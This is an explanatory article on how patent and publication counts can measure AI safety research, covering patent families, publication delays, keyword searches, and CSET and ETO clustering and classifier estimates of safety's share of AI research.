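# Measuring the Development of AI Safety Technology from Patents and Publications

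## What patents and papers record about a technology

Patent and publication statistics count patent documents and scientific papers to measure technical activity. Nobody can observe invention directly, but many inventors apply for patents and many researchers publish papers, and public databases record their names and the dates of their documents. Economists and governments use these counts to judge how fast a technology is growing, which organisations are developing it, and in which countries. The OECD's *Patent Statistics Manual* (2009), the standard guide, explains which conclusions patent statistics can and cannot support.

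AI safety technology means technical methods meant to prevent, detect or limit unintended or harmful behaviour of AI systems. A regulator might use patents and papers to study whether safety work is growing, who does it, and whether it reaches products. These records provide better evidence on some of these questions than on others, because people produce them for other purposes. An applicant applies for a patent to secure a legal right, and a researcher writes a paper to report a result.

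### The patent document

A patent gives its holder the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention in a given territory, normally for 20 years from filing. To be patented, an invention must fall within patentable subject matter, be new, involve an inventive step (not be obvious to a specialist) and have some industrial use, according to *Datafields*, a handbook chapter from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trade marks.

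An invented example illustrates what the document contains. An attacker can sometimes alter an image of a stop sign so that an image classifier mistakes it for a speed limit sign, even though a person sees no change. Suppose a company invents a detector for such images. It runs each image through the classifier twice, the second time slightly blurred, and raises an alarm if the two results differ.

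The first page of the company's application has a title, a short abstract, names, dates and numbers. A description, usually with drawings, then explains how to build the detector and its advantages over existing methods. The claims come last and define what the patent protects, as the European Patent Office explains in *First time here?*. Claim 1 would cover the comparison of the two results in general terms, and later claims would narrow it, for instance to one kind of blurring. An analyst who reads only abstracts learns a patent's subject but may misjudge how much it covers.

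Examiners and other staff also assign classification codes, which mark the technical field. Most offices use the International Patent Classification (IPC), and the European and United States offices jointly created a second system, the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC). The code C07H21/04, for example, marks inventions that involve nucleic acids. Codes are useful for worldwide searches because they work across languages. But they describe an invention's technical content and often omit its purpose. The detector would probably receive codes for neural networks and image recognition, which also apply to thousands of inventions unrelated to safety.

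A patent names both the inventor, who devised the method, and the applicant, usually the inventor's employer, who filed for the patent. Analysts commonly use the inventor's address to determine the country of origin. Ownership is harder to trace because a company can sell a patent or be sold itself, and WIPO warns in its notes on method that the public record does not always show the current owner.

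A patent also cites earlier patents and scientific papers. The applicant supplies some of these citations, and the examiner adds others while looking for earlier work that would be grounds to reject the claims. A citation to a paper is some evidence that the invention drew on research.

No field records whether anybody built or sold the detector, so patents give only indirect evidence on the third question. Applicants pay fees at each stage and in each country, so continued payment suggests that they expect some return. Analysts often treat publication in two or more jurisdictions (an international patent family) as a sign of the same expectation.

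An invention protected in several countries can produce many documents, such as an application and a grant in the United States, another pair in Japan, and a search report in Europe. In a practice dataset on drones in WIPO's *Counting Patent Data*, 49,508 publications came from 15,776 applications, which in turn came from only 9,358 first filings. Counting publications would have overstated the number of inventions about fivefold. Analysts therefore count patent families. A patent family comprises the first filing and all other documents, in any country, that cover the same invention.

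Definitions of a patent family differ. In a simple family, all members share exactly the same first filing or combination of first filings, while an extended family also includes members that share only some of them. The choice of definition matters most in computing, where applicants often base one application on many earlier ones. In the drones data, one application for a wireless power system listed 146 earlier filings and belonged to an extended family of 340 publications.

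### From first filing to decision

Suppose the company files its application for the detector in the United States on 1 April 2024. This first filing sets the priority date, the date in the record closest to the research. The company then has 12 months to file in other countries and keep that date. If it uses the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which allows one international application in place of many national ones, it can wait up to 30 months, until October 2026, before deciding where to continue.

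Patent applications are not public at first. The United States Patent and Trademark Office publishes an application promptly after 18 months from the earliest filing date, or sooner if the applicant asks, under the statute reprinted in its examination manual. For the detector, this means October 2025. Most other countries follow the same rule. The legal commentary *Publication of Pending Nonprovisional Applications* points out that an American applicant can opt out, which keeps the application hidden until a patent issues.

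Meanwhile the application waits for an examiner. The office's director, Squires (2026), testified to Congress that in February 2026 the average wait was 22.2 months for the examiner's first letter and 27.9 months for a final outcome. At that pace the company would hear from the examiner in early February 2026 and have its outcome around the end of July. The outcome is either a patent or what USPTO's *Patents data at a glance* calls an abandoned application. Many applicants give up after an examiner rejects their claims. The office's usual average leaves out applicants who ask for continued examination, so contested cases can last much longer.

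DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, still had no patent on the claims in one of its applications more than six and a half years after filing. It filed the application, for a method of training machine learning models, on 18 January 2019, according to Mondaq's *Ex parte Desjardins bolsters patent eligibility for AI related inventions*. In September 2025 an appeals panel at the USPTO overturned a rejection of the claims as unpatentable subject matter. The panel left in place a second rejection, for obviousness, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes in *New eyes on AI*.

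Patent offices also differ in speed and strictness. Mondaq's *Japan Patent Office publishes its yearly status report for 2026* gives 9.1 months as the average time to a first letter in Japan, although the two offices may start counting at different steps. One office can also grant a patent that another refuses to the same patent family. A series based on grants therefore reflects the speed and strictness of examiners as well as inventive activity, while one based on applications includes inventions that no office will ever accept as new.

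Rule changes can also affect the counts. Until 2001 the USPTO published only granted patents. When it began publishing applications too, the number of American documents jumped without a similar increase in invention. The DeepMind case may have a similar but milder effect. The USPTO made the ruling binding on later cases in November 2025 (USPTO, *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision*, 2025). In an April 2026 press release, the USPTO (2026) quoted Squires crediting the ruling, among other measures, with bringing in more applications. Part of any rise in American AI patents after 2025 could come from applicants who now expect better odds of getting a patent.

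The publication delay causes the most common misreading. The most recent years of a series seem to fall because the documents are not yet public, an effect analysts call truncation. The table below follows a hypothetical field in which first filings grow by almost 30 per cent a year. It assumes that applicants file evenly through the year, that offices publish every application after exactly 18 months, and that they decide every case after 28 months. The analyst counts the documents on 1 October 2026.

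| Year of first filing | Applications filed | Public on 1 October 2026 | Decided by 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2022 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 2023 | 168 | 168 | 168 |
| 2024 | 216 | 216 | 90 |
| 2025 | 280 | 70 | 0 |

The analyst sees only the third and fourth columns. In the third, activity drops by two thirds between 2024 and 2025, although the true figure rose from 216 to 280, because only applications from the first three months of 2025 have been published. The fourth column, which counts decided cases, starts to fall a year earlier. A regulator who relied on either column would conclude that companies had lost interest in safety just as their work on it reached a peak. Citation counts also understate recent activity, because new patents and papers have had little time to be cited.

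WIPO's handbook recommends that analysts leave out the last two to three years or explain the apparent drop in recent filings. Statisticians can also estimate the missing filings, and Hélène Dernis at the OECD developed techniques for this. A third option is to count by year of publication, which removes the drop but shifts every trend to a later date. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* reports that published patent families on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) doubled from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025, and it attributes the increase to research and commercial interest that followed the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. The Japanese company SoftBank holds 2,985 of these families, nearly all of them filed in 2023 and published in 2025. They account for most of Japan's rise from 398 families in 2024 to 3,835 in 2025. A chart by publication year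 would therefore show a burst of filing by one company in 2023 as a nationwide increase in 2025.

### Papers and preprints

A scientific paper records a method or finding, the evidence for it, the authors and their employers, and the earlier work it draws on. AI researchers often first post a paper on a public server as a preprint, without waiting for peer review. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and acknowledges that its focus on peer-reviewed work is a limitation, since safety research often appears first on preprint servers.

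The team behind the detector could post a preprint on 2 April 2024, the day after the patent filing. Readers would then know the method 18 months before the application became public. Posting the preprint before filing could defeat the application, because examiners test novelty against scientific papers as well as earlier patents.

Posting a preprint costs little or nothing, and no examiner checks whether the idea is new. A university group with no product to protect gains credit from a paper and has little reason to pay for a patent. A company may patent a method to gain exclusive rights, or publish it to build a reputation that helps recruit researchers. If it wants neither, it keeps the method secret, and the method appears in neither patents nor papers.

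Patent and paper counts can diverge widely, as they have for generative AI. The number of papers on it rose from 116 in 2014 to more than 34,000 in 2023, according to Mondaq's *WIPO issues a patent landscape report on generative artificial intelligence*. Over 45 per cent of all the papers published through 2023 appeared in that year, compared with only a little over 25 per cent of the patents. Much of that gap may be due to delay, since patents published in 2023 mostly describe work from 2021 and 2022. An analyst who compared the two counts year by year could easily mistake the delay for a lack of commercial interest.

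A count of papers may include the same work more than once, because it can appear as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article, and no office links these versions as patent offices link the members of a patent family. Because papers are relatively easy to publish, the literature also contains many methods that nobody ever used outside an experiment.

### What counts as safety

Four kinds of method illustrate the definition of AI safety technology:

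- **Robustness** methods keep a system working when its inputs are noisy or hostile. The detector belongs here.
- **Interpretability** methods help people to see what inside a model produced a result, for example which features of a scan led to a diagnosis.
- **Monitoring** methods watch a system in use and raise an alarm when, say, the incoming data no longer resemble the data from which it learned.
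- **Control of harmful outputs** covers filters and training methods that stop a chatbot from giving instructions for a weapon.

Inventions that improve both a product and its safety are hard to classify. In training with human feedback, for example, people compare a language model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the answers people prefer. The resulting model refuses more of the requests it should refuse, and it also follows ordinary instructions better, which makes it a better product. Counting the method as safety adds a good deal of routine product development to the series, while leaving it out omits one of the main techniques for controlling harmful outputs.

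Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh identified safety research by motive, excluding any paper that did not state a clear need for safe AI. Under that rule, human-feedback training counts as safety research. So does a large body of work on noise and outliers, the most frequent of the eight types of risk they identified, even though a classifier that handles messy data is useful for its accuracy alone. Motive is a workable test for papers, because researchers normally explain why they did the work, but it is weaker for patents. A patent attorney could describe human-feedback training as a way to improve the quality of responses without using the word "safety". Since no definition removes this difficulty, a careful study would report its count both with and without methods that serve both safety and performance.

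### Searching and grouping

Even with a perfect definition, analysts still have to find the documents. The USPTO alone received 603,194 applications in 2024, and China's office received nearly two million, according to WIPO's *Patents highlights*. Analysts therefore search by keyword and classification code, but keywords also match irrelevant documents. WIPO's handbook gives the example of a search for pigs, which also returns toy pigs and the devices called pigs that clean pipelines. Searches for "safety" and "alignment" likewise return documents about seat belts and car wheels.

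Two measures describe how well a search performs. Precision is the share of the retrieved documents that are on the subject. Recall is the share of all documents on the subject that the search retrieves. Suppose 200 safety patents exist and a search returns 250 documents, 150 of which are safety patents. Its precision is 150 out of 250, or 60 per cent, and its recall is 150 out of 200, or 75 per cent. Broader search terms usually raise recall and lower precision.

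For their review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh ran a database search that combined terms for AI with variants of "safe", "robust" and "align". It produced 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following references from 11 influential papers. After screening, they kept 383. The database search therefore had a precision of between 10 and 14 per cent by their own criteria, depending on how many of the 383 came from the references. Its recall is unknown because nobody has a complete list of safety papers to check it against.

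Newer methods rely less on exact words. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. A patent on "manipulated inputs" and a paper on "adversarial examples" share no keyword, but their embeddings should be similar. A cluster is a group of documents that an algorithm puts together because they are similar or cite one another. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has sorted the world's patents into more than 116,000 clusters. ETO's *Documentation* cautions that a human expert would sometimes group the patents differently.

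After an algorithm clusters patents, someone must still decide which ones count as safety technology. If the algorithm places the detector in a cluster of 300 patents, most of which concern ordinary image recognition, that person could count the whole cluster, none of it, or only the patents that a second search picks out.

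## Three ways of counting AI safety research

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which runs ETO, has tried three ways of deciding which papers count as AI safety research. Two researchers picked clusters of papers by hand, others started from keywords, and ETO trained a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) to label papers one at a time. All three efforts used versions of the same database of scholarly articles, but their figures for the share of AI research that concerns safety or trustworthiness range from less than 1 per cent to 14 per cent.

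### Clusters chosen by hand

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, defined AI safety as technical research that aims to identify and avoid unintended behaviour in AI systems. They looked for research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. In reward learning, which includes training with human feedback, a system infers the goal it should pursue from people's behaviour or feedback, because a goal that a programmer writes down may miss what people want.

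They worked from CSET's Map of Science, which groups papers into clusters by which papers cite each other. They took 25 search terms, such as "adversarial example", "transparency" and "human feedback", from three overviews of the field. They kept the 42 clusters in which at least half of the papers concerned AI and at least 5 per cent used one of these terms. They then read 20 to 30 titles from each and dropped the clusters on other subjects, such as spelling correction and electronic health records, which left 13. Finally, they read the titles and abstracts of a random sample of papers from each remaining cluster and discarded any cluster in which fewer than 40 per cent seemed relevant. This left eight clusters with 15,197 papers.

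The 5 per cent threshold is deliberately low because relevant papers may not use any of the 25 terms. A paper describing a detector for altered images, for example, might use none of them but would almost certainly cite the well-known papers on adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model fail). It would then probably be in the same cluster as other work on the problem.

| Area | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
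|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples and tampering with training data | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying models | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from demonstrations | 2,252 | 68% |
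| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour and feedback | 1,352 | 81% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% |

The samples were large enough to estimate each share to within 10 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. Multiplying each cluster's size by its share gives about 12,700 safety papers out of 15,197, so roughly a sixth are not about safety. The study's appendix gives 56 per cent instead of 81 for the cluster on inferring goals, and 59 instead of 62 for the one on teaching robots. With those figures, the total falls only slightly, to about 12,400.

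It is harder to say how many papers the method missed. Toner and Acharya estimate that the five clusters they discarded at the last step held only about 530 relevant papers. More were probably missed in clusters that never reached the 5 per cent threshold. Toner and Acharya left out "distributional shift", a standard term for data that differ from the training data, because researchers use it throughout machine learning. They also acknowledge that some reward-learning papers may be in clusters mainly about ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

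A striking omission is a cluster of 1,268 papers on the risks and future of AI, which did not meet the requirement that half of a cluster's papers concern AI. It contains "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that set out technical problems for researchers to work on and became one of the most cited works on the subject.

For comparison, Toner and Acharya counted all the clusters in which most papers were about AI. These nearly 2,000 clusters contained more than 1.9 million papers, of which the eight safety clusters held about 0.8 per cent. They concluded that safety "may make up less than 1 percent" of AI research and presented their analysis as exploratory. The figure describes the literature as of 2021.

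Toner and Acharya had the most trouble with reward learning. They called including learning from demonstrations a borderline decision, and much of the work in the three reward learning clusters aims to make robots respond better to individual users. Without these clusters, their count would fall by 27 per cent. A larger sample would not remove the difficulty of classifying methods that serve both safety and performance.

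### What keywords catch

A simpler method is to search for words such as "safety" and "reliability", though it may not find the same research. *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (Probasco, Toney and Curlee, 2023) examines how AI researchers use such words. It takes 13 terms from the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the United States standards agency: accountability, bias, explainability, fairness, interpretability, privacy, reliability, resilience, robustness, safety, security, transparency and trust. NIST uses them to describe "trustworthy AI", a label about as broad as responsible AI. Of 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021, 322,209 (14 per cent) used at least one of the terms.

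The researchers then read the titles and abstracts of the most cited of these papers from 2021. Most used the words roughly as NIST does. But CSET reports that a significant minority of the papers with "reliability", "safety", "security" or "resilience" described how AI could improve some other system. For example, a paper on AI cameras that check whether cyclists wear helmets is about the cyclists' safety, not the AI's. "Bias" referred equally often to unfair discrimination and to a technical component of an algorithm.

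Another reason "reliability" and "robustness" are common is that researchers routinely test whether a new model is reliable or robust and mention the result in the abstract, whatever the paper is about. In *Who Cares About Trust?*, Toney and Probasco (2023) found AI papers with the word "reliability" in 15,103 clusters of the Map of Science, compared with 9,120 for "safety" and 958 for "fairness". A word used that widely is a weak indicator of a paper's subject.

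Toney and Probasco therefore used the keywords only to locate clusters. They kept the 18 in which at least 25 per cent of the papers contained one of the 13 terms in their title or abstract. The share was highest, at 52 per cent, in a cluster on explainable machine learning, and it was 50 per cent in the cluster on adversarial attacks. Adversarial attacks are one of the central problems of AI safety, yet a keyword search would miss half of the papers in that cluster and include unrelated papers on bicycle helmets.

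As a check, Toney and Probasco reviewed the titles of the "core" papers in each cluster, which they identified by age, citations and links to the rest of the cluster. All were relevant to trustworthy AI. This is weaker evidence than a random sample would provide, since core papers are the most likely to be typical of their cluster. It supports the choice of the 18 clusters but does not show how many papers at their edges are about trustworthy AI.

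Trustworthy AI is also a broader category than AI safety. Four of the 18 clusters deal mainly with privacy, including federated learning, which trains a model without collecting everyone's data in one place. Two concern fairness or gender bias. Three deal with fraud against face and iris recognition, one with the security of robot software, and one with watermarks that can show who owns a neural network. Only the remaining seven plainly concern AI safety technology: explainable models (two clusters), testing, uncertainty estimates, tampering with training data, and adversarial attacks (two clusters).

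Four of those seven are the closest matches in the newer map to clusters that Toner and Acharya chose. None of Toner and Acharya's three reward-learning clusters has a match among the 18, probably because none of NIST's terms describes that work. The keyword method therefore leaves out the research most similar to human-feedback training. Conversely, Toner and Acharya rejected a cluster in which 15 per cent of the papers were relevant and they could identify no theme. Its closest match in the newer map qualified for Toney and Probasco's list as research on explainable reinforcement learning.

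ETO's *Who cares about trust?* reports that the 18 clusters contained 29,858 articles from the latest five years. ETO noted that its classifier had found a similar number of safety articles, about 30,000, but called the comparison very rough. The similar totals don't confirm each other, because the two counts cover different research. ETO's definition of safety excludes most privacy research, which fills several of the 18 clusters, and includes reward learning, which the clusters largely lack.

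### Labels for single papers

ETO's classifier assesses each paper separately, so it can find a safety paper in a cluster about something else. ETO defines AI safety research as work on ensuring that AI systems work as intended in real use, with as few harmful side effects as possible. This deliberately broad definition covers robustness, explainability, alignment with human intentions, monitoring and testing. It also covers unwanted bias and some work on governance and user training, which makes it broader than AI safety technology.

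General improvements in accuracy do not count, nor does the use of AI against crime or computer intrusion, so the helmet cameras would be excluded. Research agendas do not count either, which would probably be a second reason to exclude "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

To train the classifier, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of these using the same written definition, and the two groups agreed on 75 per cent, which leaves about 64 articles in dispute. A classifier cannot settle these disagreements, because nobody has a correct answer to compare its output with.

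A few thousand labels are not many for training, so ETO used weak supervision. Staff wrote 83 simple rules, most of which looked for particular words, publication venues or dates. A rule might mark every abstract that mentions adversarial inputs. ETO kept only rules that were right at least 74 per cent of the time on a set of development articles. Software combined the rules' results into provisional labels for a larger collection, which included 15,000 articles that nobody had read. ETO then trained the classifier on the provisional labels and tested it against human labels.

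In the test, the classifier had a precision of 73.1 per cent and a recall of 79.8 per cent, which is respectable for a subject with such vague borders. However, ETO had deliberately included material from safety-relevant conferences, workshops and repositories among the human-labelled articles, because a random sample of all AI research would have contained very few safety articles to learn from.

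ETO's other published scores show how unusual the mix was. The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). ETO gives an F1 of 76.3 per cent for safety articles and an average of 82.5 per cent over safety and non-safety articles, so the F1 for non-safety articles must be 88.7 per cent. These numbers are consistent only if about 31 per cent of the test articles concerned safety. In a test of 1,000 articles, about 309 would concern safety, and the classifier would find 247 of them. It would also wrongly flag 91 of the other 691.

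### The rare-category problem

Precision measured on a test set with 31 per cent safety articles is a poor guide to precision in a literature where the true share is perhaps 2 per cent. Suppose 100,000 AI papers include 2,000 on safety, and a classifier finds 90 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the rest. It returns 1,800 safety papers and 1,960 false positives. Precision is then 1,800 out of 3,760, or 48 per cent, and the analyst reports a safety share of 3.8 per cent, almost twice the real one.

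The same classifier performs very differently when the subject is common:

| True share of safety papers | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 27,900 | 1,380 | 95% | 29.3% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% | 10.8% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 1,960 | 48% | 3.8% |

The rows differ only in their mix of papers. A developer who tested the classifier on the first mix would report 95 per cent precision, but a regulator who applied it to the whole literature would find that more than half of its hits were wrong.

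ETO's classifier wrongly flagged about 13 per cent of the non-safety articles in its test (91 out of 691). Its error rate across all AI research must be much lower, because it flags only about 2 per cent of AI articles in total. The test probably contained many borderline articles, whereas most AI research, such as a paper on faster image compression, is easy to rule out. The test therefore exaggerates both how common safety articles are and how hard the others are to reject. The first effect raises measured precision and the second lowers it, and the published scores do not show which is stronger.

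Anyone who knew the precision and recall in the full literature could correct the measured share with a short formula:

true share = measured share × precision ÷ recall

A measured share of 2 per cent could correspond to different true shares, depending on precision and recall. If the test scores held everywhere, the true share would be 1.8 per cent, since false hits and missed papers would nearly cancel out. If precision were 48 per cent and recall stayed the same, the true share would be 1.2 per cent. If precision held but recall were only 50 per cent, the true share would be 2.9 per cent.

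Precision in the full literature is fairly easy to measure. Experts could read a random sample of 400 flagged papers and estimate precision to within about 5 percentage points, not counting uncertainty from their own disagreements. Recall is much harder to measure. In the example with 100,000 papers, the 200 safety papers that the classifier misses are among 96,240 unflagged ones. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged papers would contain about two of them, far too few for an estimate. Outsiders can at least attempt such checks, because ETO has released safety labels from the same classifier for OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of scholarly works.

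### Why the shares differ

ETO published its first results in 2024. *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2 per cent of AI research, and found that annual output grew by 315 per cent. Semafor presented the 2 per cent share as a sign of neglect, under the headline *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. A 2025 update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023 and found growth of 312 per cent, with the share again about 2 per cent.

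The latest edition covers 2019 to 2024. In the Research Almanac, ETO's online collection of these statistics, *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with American authors (21 per cent of the total) and 6,772 with Chinese authors (12 per cent). Both figures imply a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026) puts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine at roughly 10 per cent of English-language AI research, which implies about two million AI articles in the period. The safety share would then be a little under 3 per cent. This estimate is rough because it uses rounded figures, but it suggests that "about 2 per cent" is now slightly too low.

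| Count | Years | Papers counted | Share of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya, eight clusters | up to 2021 | 15,197 | 0.8% |
| Probasco and colleagues, 13 keywords | 2010–2021 | 322,209 | 14% |
| ETO, classifier | 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | about 2% |
| ETO, classifier | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |
| ETO, classifier | 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (implied) | just under 3% (implied) |

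Most of the gap between 14 per cent and the other figures comes from differences in what the researchers counted. The 14 per cent measures the use of certain words, and Probasco and her colleagues did not present it as the size of a research field. An official who quoted it as the share of AI research devoted to safety would overstate that share by a factor of five or more under ETO's definition.

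ETO's share is more than double Toner and Acharya's, partly because ETO includes fairness, monitoring and many other topics they did not look for, and can count single papers outside safety clusters. ETO also started in 2017, just as robustness research began to grow rapidly. Toner and Acharya divided by the number of AI papers from all years, including many from before 2014, when their robustness clusters contained almost no papers.

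The choice of comparison group can change the share as much as the definition of AI safety can. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used a language model to classify every paper accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It counted 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2 per cent of the total, and the share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. A higher share is unsurprising, because these conferences are selective and leave out most applied work, such as the many papers on AI in medicine. The 2019 figure suggests a narrow definition of safety, because researchers were already publishing many papers on adversarial examples alone by then.

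Semafor used ETO's data to report that safety accounted for 5 per cent of AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021 and 1 per cent of those by Chinese authors. The data exclude articles published only in Chinese. Toner and Acharya had tried Chinese translations of their keywords and found no further clusters, which is mild evidence that a language filter does not miss a large separate literature.

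### When a growth rate can be trusted

Growth rates are often accurate even when the counts behind them are not. Suppose a search finds only 45 per cent of safety papers but never includes a paper on another subject. Its count will be far too low, but if it finds the same proportion every year, its growth rate will be right, because the error cancels when the analyst divides the last year's count by the first year's.

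False hits do not cancel out as completely. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reported that all AI research grew by 121 per cent between 2017 and 2022, while safety research grew by 315 per cent. The next table shows what the classifier from the earlier example would count if these rates are correct and we start from 100,000 AI papers. That classifier finds 90 per cent of safety papers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others.

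| | 2017 | 2022 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | 100,000 | 221,000 | 121% |
| Safety papers | 2,000 | 8,300 | 315% |
| Correctly flagged | 1,800 | 7,470 | 315% |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,960 | 4,254 | 117% |
| Total the analyst sees | 3,760 | 11,724 | 212% |

The wrongly flagged papers come from AI research in general and grow at about its pace, which lowers the measured growth of safety research from 315 to 212 per cent. This strengthens ETO's finding that safety research appears to grow faster than AI research as a whole. If the classifier's error rates stayed constant, false hits of this kind could not explain the difference and would hide part of it.

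However, the error rates may have changed over time, mainly because of shifts in vocabulary. In Toney and Probasco's cluster on adversarial attacks, the share of papers with at least one of the 13 keywords rose from 25 to 57 per cent as the cluster began to grow rapidly around 2017. If a cluster doubled in size while its keyword share rose that much, a keyword count would more than quadruple. Researchers had a motive to adopt these keywords, since CSET found that prestigious AI conferences have used more of them in their calls for papers since 2019. ETO's classifier relies partly on keywords through its rules, so it could count some of this change in language as a change in research.

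ETO's rules also used publication dates. Treating recent papers as more likely to concern safety makes sense for labelling individual papers, but it builds some growth into a time series. ETO has not published how much weight the dates carry, so the size of the effect is unknown. Retraining the classifier without dates would be a simple test of whether the 315 per cent figure holds.

Hand-picking clusters introduces its own bias. Toner and Acharya judged clusters by the titles of papers from the previous five years, which favours topics that were active at the end of the period. A safety topic that was popular in 2012 and then faded would probably not have been selected. Their charts show strong growth in all three areas, partly because they chose topics that had recently been active.

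Different editions of ETO's figures cannot safely be compared because the underlying database has changed. ETO put the American share of safety articles at 40 per cent for 2017 to 2022, 30 per cent for 2018 to 2023 and 21 per cent for 2019 to 2024. *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* explains that in 2025 ETO dropped one of its main sources, which removed about 7 per cent of publications, and replaced its method of assigning authors to organisations and countries. Some national counts fell as a result. ETO found that losing the source had little effect on aggregate figures, but the new method of assigning authors could well have changed the national shares.

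Comparing countries within one edition avoids this problem, because ETO applied the same classifier and affiliation method to both. In the 2019 to 2024 data, safety articles with American authors grew by 66 per cent and those with Chinese authors by 365 per cent. A modest difference in error rates could not explain a gap this wide. Some of the Chinese growth could still come from researchers who switched from publishing in Chinese to English, because the count would miss their earlier papers.

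## CSET's map of patent clusters

Toner and Acharya could look for safety research in clusters because CSET had already mapped the world's papers. CSET has since built a similar map for patents, which ETO released to the public in July 2026 as the Map of Patents. CSET merged 130 million patent documents into 70 million simple patent families and sorted these into 116,370 clusters, an average of about 600 families each. Nobody had to define the subjects in advance, so researchers could in principle use the map to find groups of safety inventions that have no classification code.

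### From documents to clusters

CSET links patent families based on the similarity of their titles and abstracts, the similarity of their classification codes, and whether one family cites the other. It measures both kinds of similarity using embeddings from a language model. For the codes, the model embeds the written CPC and IPC descriptions, so two patents with different codes for related subjects can still count as similar.

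Each family then becomes a point in a network, and each link has a weight that reflects the strength of the connection. ETO leaves out design patents, plant patents and families with no title or abstract in any language. The text comparison does not use the claims or the description, which make up most of a patent document.

ETO describes the language model as a pretrained, multilingual SentenceTransformer, which produces embeddings of whole sentences. The documentation does not name the exact model or give the weights of the three signals. It also omits the resolution, the setting that determines whether the method produces a few large clusters or many small ones. An outsider can therefore follow the method but could not rebuild the map from the documentation alone.

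CSET divides the network with the Leiden algorithm, which looks for the grouping with the highest modularity. Modularity is the share of link weight that falls inside groups, minus the share that would fall there if the links were random. A high value means families have strong links within their own group and weak links to other groups.

The algorithm involves some chance, so two runs can place the same patent in different clusters. CSET runs it five times and keeps a link between two patent families only if they share a cluster in at least two runs. It then runs the algorithm once more on the remaining links. CSET breaks up every cluster with fewer than 50 families and moves each family to the remaining cluster it is most strongly connected to. It adds back families that dropped out during the process in successive rounds, because some of them connect only to other families that have not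 yet been added back.

The minimum of 50 patent families matters for safety technology because much of it is new and specialised. If only 40 families concerned watermarks that identify the owner of a neural network, they could not form their own cluster. They would probably join a larger one on marking images or video, whose title might not mention neural networks.

The clusters also date from December 2025, when CSET last recalculated them. Since then, it has added new families to existing clusters but has not created new clusters. Because of the 18-month publication delay, most applications that were public in December 2025 dated from June 2024 or earlier. Safety methods for chatbots and AI agents that companies filed later will therefore be put in existing clusters until the next recalculation, even if there are hundreds of them.

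### Five patents with conflicting links

Five invented patents illustrate how the signals combine. Patent A is the detector for altered images, and patent B is a method of training an image classifier to resist such alterations. Patents C, D and E are braking controllers for cars. C ignores altered camera images, D reacts to pedestrians, and E adjusts to wet roads.

C's abstract is mostly about altered images, so its text resembles that of A and B. But C cites only D and E, and its codes are mainly for vehicle brakes. The table gives a possible strength for each link, and pairs not listed have no link.

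| Pair | Text | Citation | Codes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| A–C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B–C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C–D | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| C–E | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| D–E | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

Based on text alone, the links have a total strength of 3.2. If C joins A and B, links with a combined strength of 2.8 fall inside the two groups, a share of 0.875. To find the share expected by chance, we add up the link strengths of the patents in each group, divide each sum by 6.4 (twice the total, because each link has two ends), square the results and add them. This gives (4.4 ÷ 6.4)² + (2.0 ÷ 6.4)², or 0.57. Modularity is the actual share minus the expected share, or 0.30. If C joins D and E instead, modularity is only 0.12, so the algorithm would place C with the safety patents.

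| Signals used | Modularity with C in the safety group | Modularity with C in the braking group |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Citations only | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| All three, text counted five times | 0.23 | 0.20 |

With equal weights, C is grouped with the brakes because its citations and codes together outweigh its text. It moves to the safety group only if text counts more than four times as much as each of the other signals. Either group fits, since C is both a brake and a safety method, but each family can belong to only one cluster. CSET's documentation doesn't give the weights, so readers can't tell from it which cluster a family like C would fall into.

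Combining signals also helps with patents that have few citations. If A were a new application with no citations in either direction, a citation network would leave it isolated, but its text and codes would still link it to B.

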